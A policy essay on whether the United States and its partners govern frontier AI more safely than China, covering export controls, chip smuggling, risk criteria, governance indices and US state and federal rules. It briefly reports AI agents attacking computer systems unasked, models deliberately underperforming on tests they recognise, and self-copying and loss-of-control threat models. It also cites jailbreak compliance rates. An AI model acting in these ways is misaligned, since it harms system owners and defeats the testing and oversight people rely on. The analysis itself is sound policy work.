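# Whether the United States and its partners govern frontier AI more safely than the states denied AI compute

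## The argument for concentrating compute and the assumption it rests on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems built on them. Developers train these models by running enormous amounts of data through specialised chips, then use the same kinds of chip to run the finished models for users. The chips and the data centres that hold them are called compute. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls, which are rules on what its companies may sell abroad, to keep the best AI chips out of China while selling them to friendly states.

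American officials and companies defend these controls on several grounds, including military advantage and catastrophic risk, which is the risk that AI causes mass casualties or comparable irreversible harm because someone misuses it, steals it or loses control of it. The compute-concentration argument holds that keeping frontier compute within a few allied states reduces catastrophic risk because those states will govern AI more safely than the states they shut out. That assumption about safer governance is a factual claim about governments and companies, which evidence can support or undermine.

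### Who may buy the chips

Models have improved predictably as developers used more compute to build them. *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, attributes most of the past decade's gains to this increase in compute. Few firms can supply the advanced chips this requires. Nvidia and AMD design them in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Chinese factories cannot buy those machines. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that they instead make advanced chips with repeated passes on older equipment, which ruins many of the chips and raises the cost of the rest. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the 2026 output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker,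 at 4% of Nvidia's by total processing performance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, bars sales of Nvidia's best chips to China but allows some sales of less advanced ones. In January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips and began reviewing applications case by case. The rule caps sales of a product to China at half the volume sold to customers in the United States. According to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026), American firms have since won approval to sell about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, including Nvidia's H200, which is powerful but not the company's most advanced chip.

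Renting chips was easier still, because the law covered their sale but not their remote use. BIS moved to close that route with a rule in force since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a state under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Data centres that already serve Chinese firms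 have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rental route is not yet fully closed as of early December 2026.

The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a Biden-era plan to sort all countries into licensing tiers, which BIS never enforced. "Allied states" therefore describes current practice more than it names a legal category. The term here covers the United States and those it lets buy or host advanced chips in quantity, namely the European Union, the United Kingdom and the Gulf partners.

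### What the Nvidia scandal shows

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. The US Commerce and Justice Departments are investigating whether it routed large quantities of chips to Chinese firms.

Nvidia says that by the summer of 2025 it had put Megaspeed on an internal block list. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation republished in The Business Times, cites shipping records showing that Megaspeed received more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips over the following eight months. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on compliance with trade law. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, one of them an Nvidia employee, over the smuggling of 74 servers with Nvidia's advanced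 Blackwell chips. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He still denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

Nobody knows how many advanced chips have leaked to China. The research group Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country by the end of 2025, according to Laidlaw (2026), *Never mind the affair*, published in the partisan outlet Blaze Media. The estimate is second-hand and its range is wide. Chinese technology companies also lease computing capacity abroad, including about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global figure cited by The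 Korea Times.

Chan judges that the export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's own chip industry in the longer run. He puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. That gap is small given the difference in planned spending. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Smuggled and rented chips, more efficient methods, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) probably help explain why the gap isn't larger.

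### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. Frontier AI can cause a catastrophe.
2. Whoever has the most compute sets the frontier.
3. Exclusion works: export controls can keep enough compute from rival states to hold them behind.
4. Allied states govern frontier AI more safely than excluded states do.
5. Therefore catastrophic risk falls if frontier compute stays concentrated in allied states.

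The comparison that follows is about step 4, the governance premise. Steps 1 to 3 establish that chip controls can decide who holds a dangerous technology, but not who should hold it, so an official in Beijing could accept all three and conclude that the chips belong in China.

The argument's other steps also have weak points. Compute matters a great deal, but the narrow gap between American and Chinese models suggests that compute alone does not determine how capable a country's models are. The best-known recent statement of the danger is *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026). He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow as AI grows more powerful. His evidence is an incident in which AI agents from the American developer OpenAI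 attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The case for treating frontier AI as dangerous therefore rests partly on a failure inside an allied state.

### The case for the governance premise

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes the argument most bluntly. Clark (2025) told Congress that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, and that AI from authoritarian nations will be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism" whatever its makers personally want. In an earlier essay, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost, Amodei gives the purpose of export controls as "keeping democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". Both passages concern whose values a powerful technology will serve, not accidents or biological weapons, and a state with good values could still be careless with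 dangerous models.

Anthropic's May 2026 paper more directly addresses safety in the narrow sense. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal body that tests models. Under a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Chinese developers also often publish their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

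Amodei's September essay adds a supporting argument about time. He wants developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability would greatly reduce the risk. But in a passage quoted by Qian, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, he writes that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If the lead is *L* months, American developers can delay by up to *L* months in total before a Chinese project that has not slowed overtakes them. Chip controls raise *L*, and so let American developers slow down for longer.

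Anthropic estimates the present lead at several months at least, which may well fall short of the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. It thinks a crackdown on smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would match his target almost exactly. But using up the whole lead, *L*, would be unsafe because it would leave a neck-and-neck race, which Anthropic argues pushes companies to skip precautions and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Only a fraction of *L* is therefore safely usable, and neither text gives that fraction.

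Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. The worry is that "get ahead first" becomes a permanent objection to any slowdown. One way to widen the gap is to advance American AI faster, including by having AI build its successors, the process that alarms Amodei. His argument also depends on the leaders using their lead to improve safety, and whether they do is a separate question about total risk.

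All of these statements come from one company, which competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain from controls on them. Independent testimony therefore matters more, though the company's interest does not refute its claims. Chan supports keeping an American edge at the frontier and agrees that Chinese models lag in basic safety features such as resistance to jailbreaks. He also describes American regulation of AI risks as largely underdeveloped and left to the private sector. His evidence supports the premise about models but offers little support for it about law. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated".

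### The denial

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, rejects a claim she often hears from Western commentators, that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China cares only about protecting the Communist Party. She says people use this misconception to block new safeguards in the United States. She accepts that Party control and censorship are central to Chinese AI regulation, and that the state reviews models before release mainly to check that they comply with content rules. But she points to a September 2026 report on frontier risks, with ties to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of AI services. The report covers attacks on critical infrastructure and a catastrophic loss of control over AI, and it calls for evaluations before deployment. Sacks also says some Chinese rules go further than Western ones, such as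 a regulation on companion chatbots that led some companies to pull their AI agents from app stores.

Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that China already has the rules American executives are asking for.

Sacks's evidence refutes the claim that China is indifferent to AI safety. It is weaker against the premise that the United States and its partners govern frontier AI more safely than the states denied compute. A report that calls for evaluations may not bind anyone, and a strict rule on companion chatbots protects vulnerable users without making a biological attack less likely. Still, her evidence means that anyone who relies on the premise has to compare what the two systems do, rather than infer the premise from the character of the regimes alone.

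### Four things "more safely" can mean

The two sides often argue about different questions because "govern more safely" has at least four meanings. It can mean that a state has binding rules that bear on catastrophic risk, and enforces them. It can mean that developers test for dangerous capabilities, build safeguards that hold, and protect their models from theft, whether or not the law requires it. It can refer to results so far, meaning the incidents on record and how released models behave. Or it can mean that one side would handle frontier AI better than the other if both had the same compute.

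Which country governs AI more safely depends on the measure. China is ahead on compulsory checks before release, because it requires companies to register their algorithms for official review before they launch, while Chan finds American policy thin and mostly in private hands. The United States is far ahead on company practice, going by the CAISI jailbreak figures.

The argument for concentrating compute recommends who should get the chips, so it depends on how safely each state would govern frontier AI if all had equal compute. Nobody can observe that directly. Law, company practice and results are evidence for it, but each can mislead. A state with little frontier compute has had few chances to produce a frontier accident, so a clean record there is weak evidence of safe governance, and the American incidents partly reflect how far ahead American developers are. Poor company practice is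 also ambiguous. Chinese developers may publish few safety tests because they are short of people and chips, in which case more compute would narrow the gap in safety testing. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, by Qian's figures. But if they publish few because no regulator or customer demands them, more compute would let them build more dangerous models with the same safety practices.

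### Why China is the test case

The US arms-embargo group also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. For those states, the premise that the United States and its partners govern frontier AI more safely is easy to accept, but the argument barely depends on it. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced AI labs pursuing the frontier. The other three have no frontier developers whose safety tests, incidents or security could be compared with the American record, and keeping chips from them does not change who sets the frontier. The main danger from them is that their agents may download, steal or rent models built by others. The premise matters much more for China, whose developers trail by months, operate under an extensive body of AI rules, and could plausibly draw level with more compute.

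## What makes a state's governance reduce catastrophic risk

When it comes to catastrophic risk, a state governs AI well to the extent that its actions make a catastrophe less likely. Most published comparisons of countries measure other things, such as how many AI policies a government has adopted or how well it uses AI in public services. To find the laws and institutions that matter, it helps to list the ways a catastrophe could happen and then consider what a government could do about each.

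### Four routes to catastrophe

Misuse by outsiders happens when people with no special access use a model to cause mass harm, for example by getting its help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. On the developer's own service, they have to get past safeguards such as refusal training and filters. They can avoid these safeguards by using an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights.

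Theft means copying a model's weights without the developer's permission, and the most likely thieves are hackers working for another state. Theft harms nobody by itself, but it gives the model to someone the developer didn't choose and shrinks the lead that Amodei wants American developers to use to work on safety.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. This can happen before the model is released to the public. Mehta (2026), who proposes borrowing tools from bank regulation in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that developers often run their most capable versions internally first, while regulation mostly takes effect when a product is released.

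A government can itself misuse the frontier models it has access to, either for a catastrophic attack or to entrench its power irreversibly. Clark's fear of authoritarian AI concerns this kind of misuse. But allied governments could misuse models too, and concentrating compute in a few states gives each of those governments more AI capability to misuse.

### Six criteria

A government can block any of these routes only if it requires developers to take precautions, finds out when those precautions fail, and can act on what it finds.

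Legal duties matter only if they apply to the companies that build frontier models and take effect early enough. A duty that begins when a product goes on sale comes too late to prevent a theft from the laboratory or an accident during internal use. Duties on companies do nothing about misuse by the state unless similar duties bind the government.

Governments learn about frontier AI mainly by testing models and receiving reports of incidents. When Mehta wrote, neither BIS nor CAISI had a legal mandate to collect mandatory reports of AI incidents. Outside testers can also have limited access to a model, so Mehta proposes weighting each hour of their testing by how much they could see, with placeholder values of 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for access to its answers alone. With those values, 1,000 hours of testing with access to answers alone count as 200 hours with full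 access, before any reduction for testers who aren't independent. Access matters more now that researchers have found models that deliberately underperform on tests they recognise.

A government can know about a danger and still lack the power to stop the model. Mehta treats this as one of the two gaps that banking regulators faced before 2008, when discovering a risk didn't lead anyone to act on it. To be useful, that power must work within days and cover models that companies run only for their own staff, though it cannot reach copies that have already left the country.

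Securing a model's weights helps protect against both theft and some forms of loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks, groups defences against theft with those against a model copying itself out of its developer's systems.

Control over release means deciding who gets a model's weights and under what conditions. Once a developer publishes the weights, the government loses most of its other means of controlling that model, and protecting them from theft becomes pointless because anyone can download them.

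Durability is the chance that a precaution survives commercial pressure or a new government. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over successive revisions without clearly justifying the change. Several companies also measure the risk they create relative to their competitors, so if every company loosens its precautions together, none looks worse by that measure. Governments also weaken their rules. Mehta cites American finance, where officials tightened the rules for designating systemically important firms in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026. Rulers who face no elections may keep a rule longer, but they can also drop it suddenly and without consulting anyone.

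Durability blocks no route by itself and supports the other five criteria on all four routes. The other five work as follows.

| Criterion | Misuse by outsiders | Theft | Loss of control | Misuse by the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Helps | Helps | Helps if they cover internal use | Helps only if they bind the government |
| Government knowledge | Helps | Helps through reports of break-ins | Helps | Can make it worse |
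| Power to stop a model | Helps until the weights are public | Too late once a thief has them | Helps if it is fast enough | Can make it worse |
| Security of weights | Keeps stolen copies from spreading | Helps most | Helps against self-copying | No effect |
| Control over release | Helps most | No effect | Limits the number of copies running | Little effect |

The same criteria work against state misuse only when somebody outside the executive applies them to the government. A government that tests models before release is among the first to learn what they can do in an attack, and the power to stop a model also lets a government pressure the company that makes it. Outside oversight requires a law that binds ministries, a legislature or auditor that can see what they do with AI, and a court that can order them to stop.

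### What the criteria leave out

Counting AI laws is a poor way to compare how countries govern AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) found some commitment to responsible AI in about 126 of 135 governments, but evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a policy was active. The content of the laws may not distinguish the leading powers either. The World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation with headquarters in Beijing, reports that Sam Daws, an adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said legislation in the EU, the United States and China is highly similar on testing, safe deployment and monitoring. His claim is hard to reconcile with Chan's account of American regulation as largely underdeveloped. The laws may cover the same topics but differ in what they require frontier developers to do.

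Content control is harder to classify because Chinese officials and companies often discuss it as a safety issue. *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (龚, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute called content safety a prominent problem at the November 2026 internet summit in Wuzhen. By content safety, he meant whether AI output is accurate and fits human values.

China's state review of chatbot content checks whether a model avoids banned political topics, which reveals little about whether it would help someone culture a pathogen. Approval also doesn't constrain anyone who downloads the weights abroad and retrains the model. The content rules increase the risk of state misuse, because deciding what chatbots may say gives the government another tool for controlling its population. Still, they give regulators two things required by the criteria, a list of available models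 and a chance to refuse a launch. Whether the review lowers catastrophic risk depends on what the reviewers test for, and they could add tests related to weapons without a new institution.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that learns of a breach of personal data must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours. This duty provides only part of the incident reporting that government knowledge requires. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights, the duty applies only if the theft also exposed personal data, and the notice goes to a privacy regulator who has no particular reason to ask what the model can do. If a runaway AI agent breaks into a hospital's patient records, the hospital has to report the breach, and the government may learn of the agent by accident. The duty therefore earns a little credit for government knowledge and none for security of weights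 or control over release. Most consumer protection, including China's rule on companion chatbots, is similar.

The Government AI Readiness Index (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, rather than how well it reduces catastrophic risk. It covers 195 countries with 69 indicators. The United States ranks first and China eighth. China ranked 23rd a year earlier, but the index's central question and method have changed since then. The researchers think China should rank even higher, because outsiders can see so little of what its government does.

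The Oxford Insights ranking puts the United States first, but largely for reasons that don't show it governs AI safely. Computing capacity and a mature AI industry raise a country's score, and they also raise the stakes of a failure, although one of the index's six pillars does cover monitoring for new risks to national security. The ranking is just as misleading about safety in the Gulf. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025) reported that the kingdom ranked first in the Middle East and North Africa, in an edition of the index that Oxford Insights has since replaced. A high rank is evidence that Saudi ministries are adopting AI, but not that a Saudi data centre could keep spies away from an American company's model weights.

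### The World Internet Conference assessment

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, comes much closer to the right question by examining how prepared 24 countries are to handle frontier AI risks. It divides governance into six dimensions and 22 indicators, which rest on 130 yes-or-no facts about laws, institutions and actions. For each indicator, researchers placed each country in one of five tiers, from S (the highest) to D. The study assesses laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, and enforcement, exercises and other actions since January 2024.

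The researchers treat a place in the top two tiers as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". Each percentage below is a share of all the country-and-indicator pairs in a dimension, so the 51% for institutions doesn't mean that half the countries have good institutions on every indicator.

| Dimension | Share in the top two tiers | Indicator with the fewest countries in those tiers |
|---|---|---|
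| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Governance structure and resources (7 of 24) |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registering AI systems and detecting anomalies (6) |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5) |
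| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

The gaps are in the areas where the six criteria are most demanding. Sixteen of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for writing and updating AI standards, which involves little confrontation with developers. Only six have them for incident reporting, and only five for the indicator that includes suspending or withdrawing a system. Rules for open models are one item within an indicator on which only five countries do well. No indicator directly measures whether developers protect their weights from theft, and the assessment doesn't measure durability because it records countries' positions on a single date.

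The appendix places the United States, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in the high-income group, and China in the upper-middle-income group with Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Thailand, Türkiye and Viet Nam. High-income countries do better overall, but because both groups are mixed, this doesn't establish whether the United States is better prepared than China. The EU has no entry of its own and is represented by France, Germany and Italy, which each get credit for EU law that applies directly there. Russia, Iran and North Korea are not included.

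Some scoring rules matter a good deal for the governance premise. Under the indicator for laws, a country with no national AI law can reach the second-highest tier if a single state has AI-specific rules and officials have investigated one AI product, so American state laws can count towards the United States' result. General data-protection statutes don't count, which fits the privacy test above, but a data-protection authority's decision against a particular AI product does. A pre-release review seems to qualify whatever the reviewers look for, so China's content checks could earn credit for safety assessment. The highest tier for laws also requires rules on AI-generated or synthetic content, which have little to do with any route to catastrophe. The study excludes military AI, and so omits much of what misuse by the state would involve.

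The study warns against using its sample to judge or rank any country's capacity. It charts countries alphabetically within income groups and calculates no national totals. A "no" means the study found no public evidence, so a secretive government can score worse than it deserves.

The writing group came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference's staff. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing institute, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. In March 2026 Zeng chaired a symposium in Beijing on the report's framework (World Internet Conference, 2026). The contributors include people from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax, but none from an American frontier developer. They also include Western specialists such as Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of the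 French organisation SaferAI, who worked with Stelling on the study of company policies.

*China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management* (Zeng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in July, credits China with "unique institutional advantages" in governing AI, including a whole-of-nation approach. Zeng's role is a reason to check which arrangements the indicators reward. It's a weaker reason to distrust the headline results, because the group that contains China comes out well below the group that contains the United States, and the appendix publishes the condition for every tier, so a critic can redo the classification.

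Adams and colleagues' index covers far more countries and starts from human rights. It scores countries on inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. The average score is about 35 out of 100. The Beijing-led group found technical safety among the weakest areas, whereas Adams and colleagues complain that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect human harms. Both can be true, since a government can do little about either technical safety or human harms. But a country could greatly improve its score on the rights index by protecting workers and disclosing its own algorithms while doing nothing about model theft.

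The rights index also leaves out the conduct of AI companies, where most of the frontier risk arises, and its evidence stops in September 2025. The methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), acknowledges that the index records whether measures exist and what they contain but does not directly assess whether they work. Unlike the Beijing-led assessment, the index takes points from governments if there is credible evidence that they deploy AI systems of a kind it classes as an unacceptable risk.

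### Averages and weakest links

Even if every score were accurate, the ranking of states could depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose state X scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on three criteria and state Y scores 0.6 on each. X has the higher average, 0.67 to 0.60, but multiplying the scores puts Y ahead, 0.22 to 0.16. The right method depends on how the three criteria interact to reduce risk.

Averaging the scores makes sense when each protection guards against a separate danger. If each score is the share of one route's risk that a state removes, and each route would otherwise carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, X is left with 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.8%, or about 1.0% in all. Y is left with 0.4% on each of the three routes, or about 1.2%. X is therefore safer despite its low score on one route. But if the route X neglects carries more than one and a half times the risk of each of the others, Y is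 safer, so the average needs to weight each route by its danger.

Multiplying the scores makes sense when every step has to succeed. To prevent a dangerous release, officials may have to detect the problem, have the legal authority to act, and act in time. If the scores are the chances of each step succeeding, and the steps are independent, X stops the release 16% of the time and Y 22%. X's excellent testing prevents few dangerous releases if its officials nearly always act too late.

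The lowest score matters most when an attacker can choose where to strike. If three companies in a state hold equally capable models, a thief will go for the one with the worst security, so X's 0.2 is a better guide to its safety than either total. The lowest score matters less when an attacker must break through layers of defence one after another, because two strong layers can make up for a weak one. If the layers fail independently, all three fail together 0.8% of the time in X (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8), compared with 6.4% in Y.

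Published indices often average measures regardless of which of these cases applies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes a score for democracy and AI governance that averages up to seven measures, including the status of a country's AI regulator, its AI legislation, a corruption index and the Oxford readiness rank. A country with no AI regulator and no AI law could score at least 7 out of 10 if it had full marks on the other five. That score may fairly describe a well-run country, but it would be a poor guide to whether anyone there could stop a dangerous model.

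Multiplying scores can mislead when one factor is near zero. Mehta estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do by multiplying its training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach. A frontier model in a sealed test environment has a reach near zero, so its estimated danger is also near zero, even though someone could connect it to the internet the next day. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value for reach above a certain level of capability. Scores for a state's protections need similar care because a single zero makes the whole product zero, which overstates the risk if the state's other measures would still help.

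It makes sense to add the risks across the four routes and, within each route, to multiply the probabilities of detection, authority and action. The total reduction in risk then depends on whether the rules last. A state whose rules would remove 80% of a risk, but have only an even chance of surviving a change of government, can expect to remove about 40% of it afterwards if nothing replaces them.

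## United States rules for frontier developers since January 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, requiring the developers of the largest AI models to report to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Since then no federal rule has put an equivalent duty on developers, and most of the binding American rules about catastrophic risk have come from state governments.

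### What Biden's order required

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president compel companies to help with national defence. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies building the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of their red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. The companies had to include any results on whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, found and exploited software vulnerabilities, influenced real events or could copy itself (Federal Register, 2023).

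The order's reporting thresholds applied until Commerce set its own. They covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone with a tightly networked computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and computing power. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations, so the government would have known which sites could train a covered model that quickly. The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. This was an early attempt to monitor foreign access to AI compute through cloud rental, which BIS moved to close off in November 2026.

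The reporting section required developers to share the results of any dangerous-capability tests they ran. It didn't require them to run tests, and it gave officials no power to block a release. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making this duty a lasting regulation in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter and answered follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The rule was still a proposal when Trump took office.

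### What the revocation ended and left standing

Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI ended the instruction to collect safety test reports from developers. He called the requirement overly burdensome and harmful to innovation, CIO Dive reported. The revocation left in place the federal testing body, which the administration later renamed CAISI, and the voluntary agreements that give it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that those agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results.

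Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to undo whatever hindered American dominance in AI. It also called for the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks and encouraged American companies to publish open-weight models. Neither the order nor the plan put safety duties on developers.

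Federal policy changed again in 2026 because of one model. CIO Dive reports that the debut of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, forced the administration to consider evaluating new models itself. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of government networks, leads a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattacks. Its director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
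2. Developers who choose to take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the government helps to choose.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to trusted partners, and the public release comes later. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. It also defines covered models by their cyber capabilities alone, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration was trying to "redo something it hastily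 dismantled", Newsday reported. His comparison makes the new order look stronger than it is in one respect, because Biden's reporting was compulsory.

The administration agreed on the details with leading companies at a White House meeting on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials did not publish them, which displeased smaller developers. A coalition of advocacy groups asked for the text in a letter to Trump, which ARI (2026) published in September. While the text stays private, outsiders can't check what the companies agreed to, and a developer that never signed up can't tell what a good submission would look like.

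### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he wants officials to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is one page long and commits the companies to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in some detail:

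- Technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from breaking into systems unintentionally.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing from outside.
- An independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports and sees that the company acts on them.

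The commitment on unintended hacking is unusually specific, and developers had disclosed such hacking in the preceding months. The external auditor also goes beyond what most companies had previously promised the government. But the Accord doesn't appoint an auditor or set a testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government. Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write industry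 standards, and the text allows for turning those measures into law later.

Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton's job includes planning responses to "SI-enabled threats", a phrase quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. But Trump described the force's main task as coordinating the federal effort to keep America in the lead. His announcement gave it no authority over developers, so its influence will depend on powers its members' agencies already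 have. The published list includes nobody from the Commerce Department, which houses BIS and CAISI, though the list may not be complete.

The Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. That could help prevent theft of model weights, but it doesn't address whether developers themselves act safely.

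The FTC may matter more to developers than either body. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under a law that long predates AI. A company that breaks a published safety promise may have deceived its customers, so this law can give some force to voluntary commitments. But it addresses catastrophic risk only indirectly, because it penalizes companies for misleading people about their precautions, and a company can avoid penalties by promising less.

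### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the first American statute aimed specifically at catastrophic risk from frontier models and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

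New York's RAISE Act starts a year later and, after amendments, resembles the Californian law closely. The largest developers face these duties in the two states:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers training models above 10^26 operations, with annual revenue over $500 million | Large frontier developers, also defined by revenue over $500 million |
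| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
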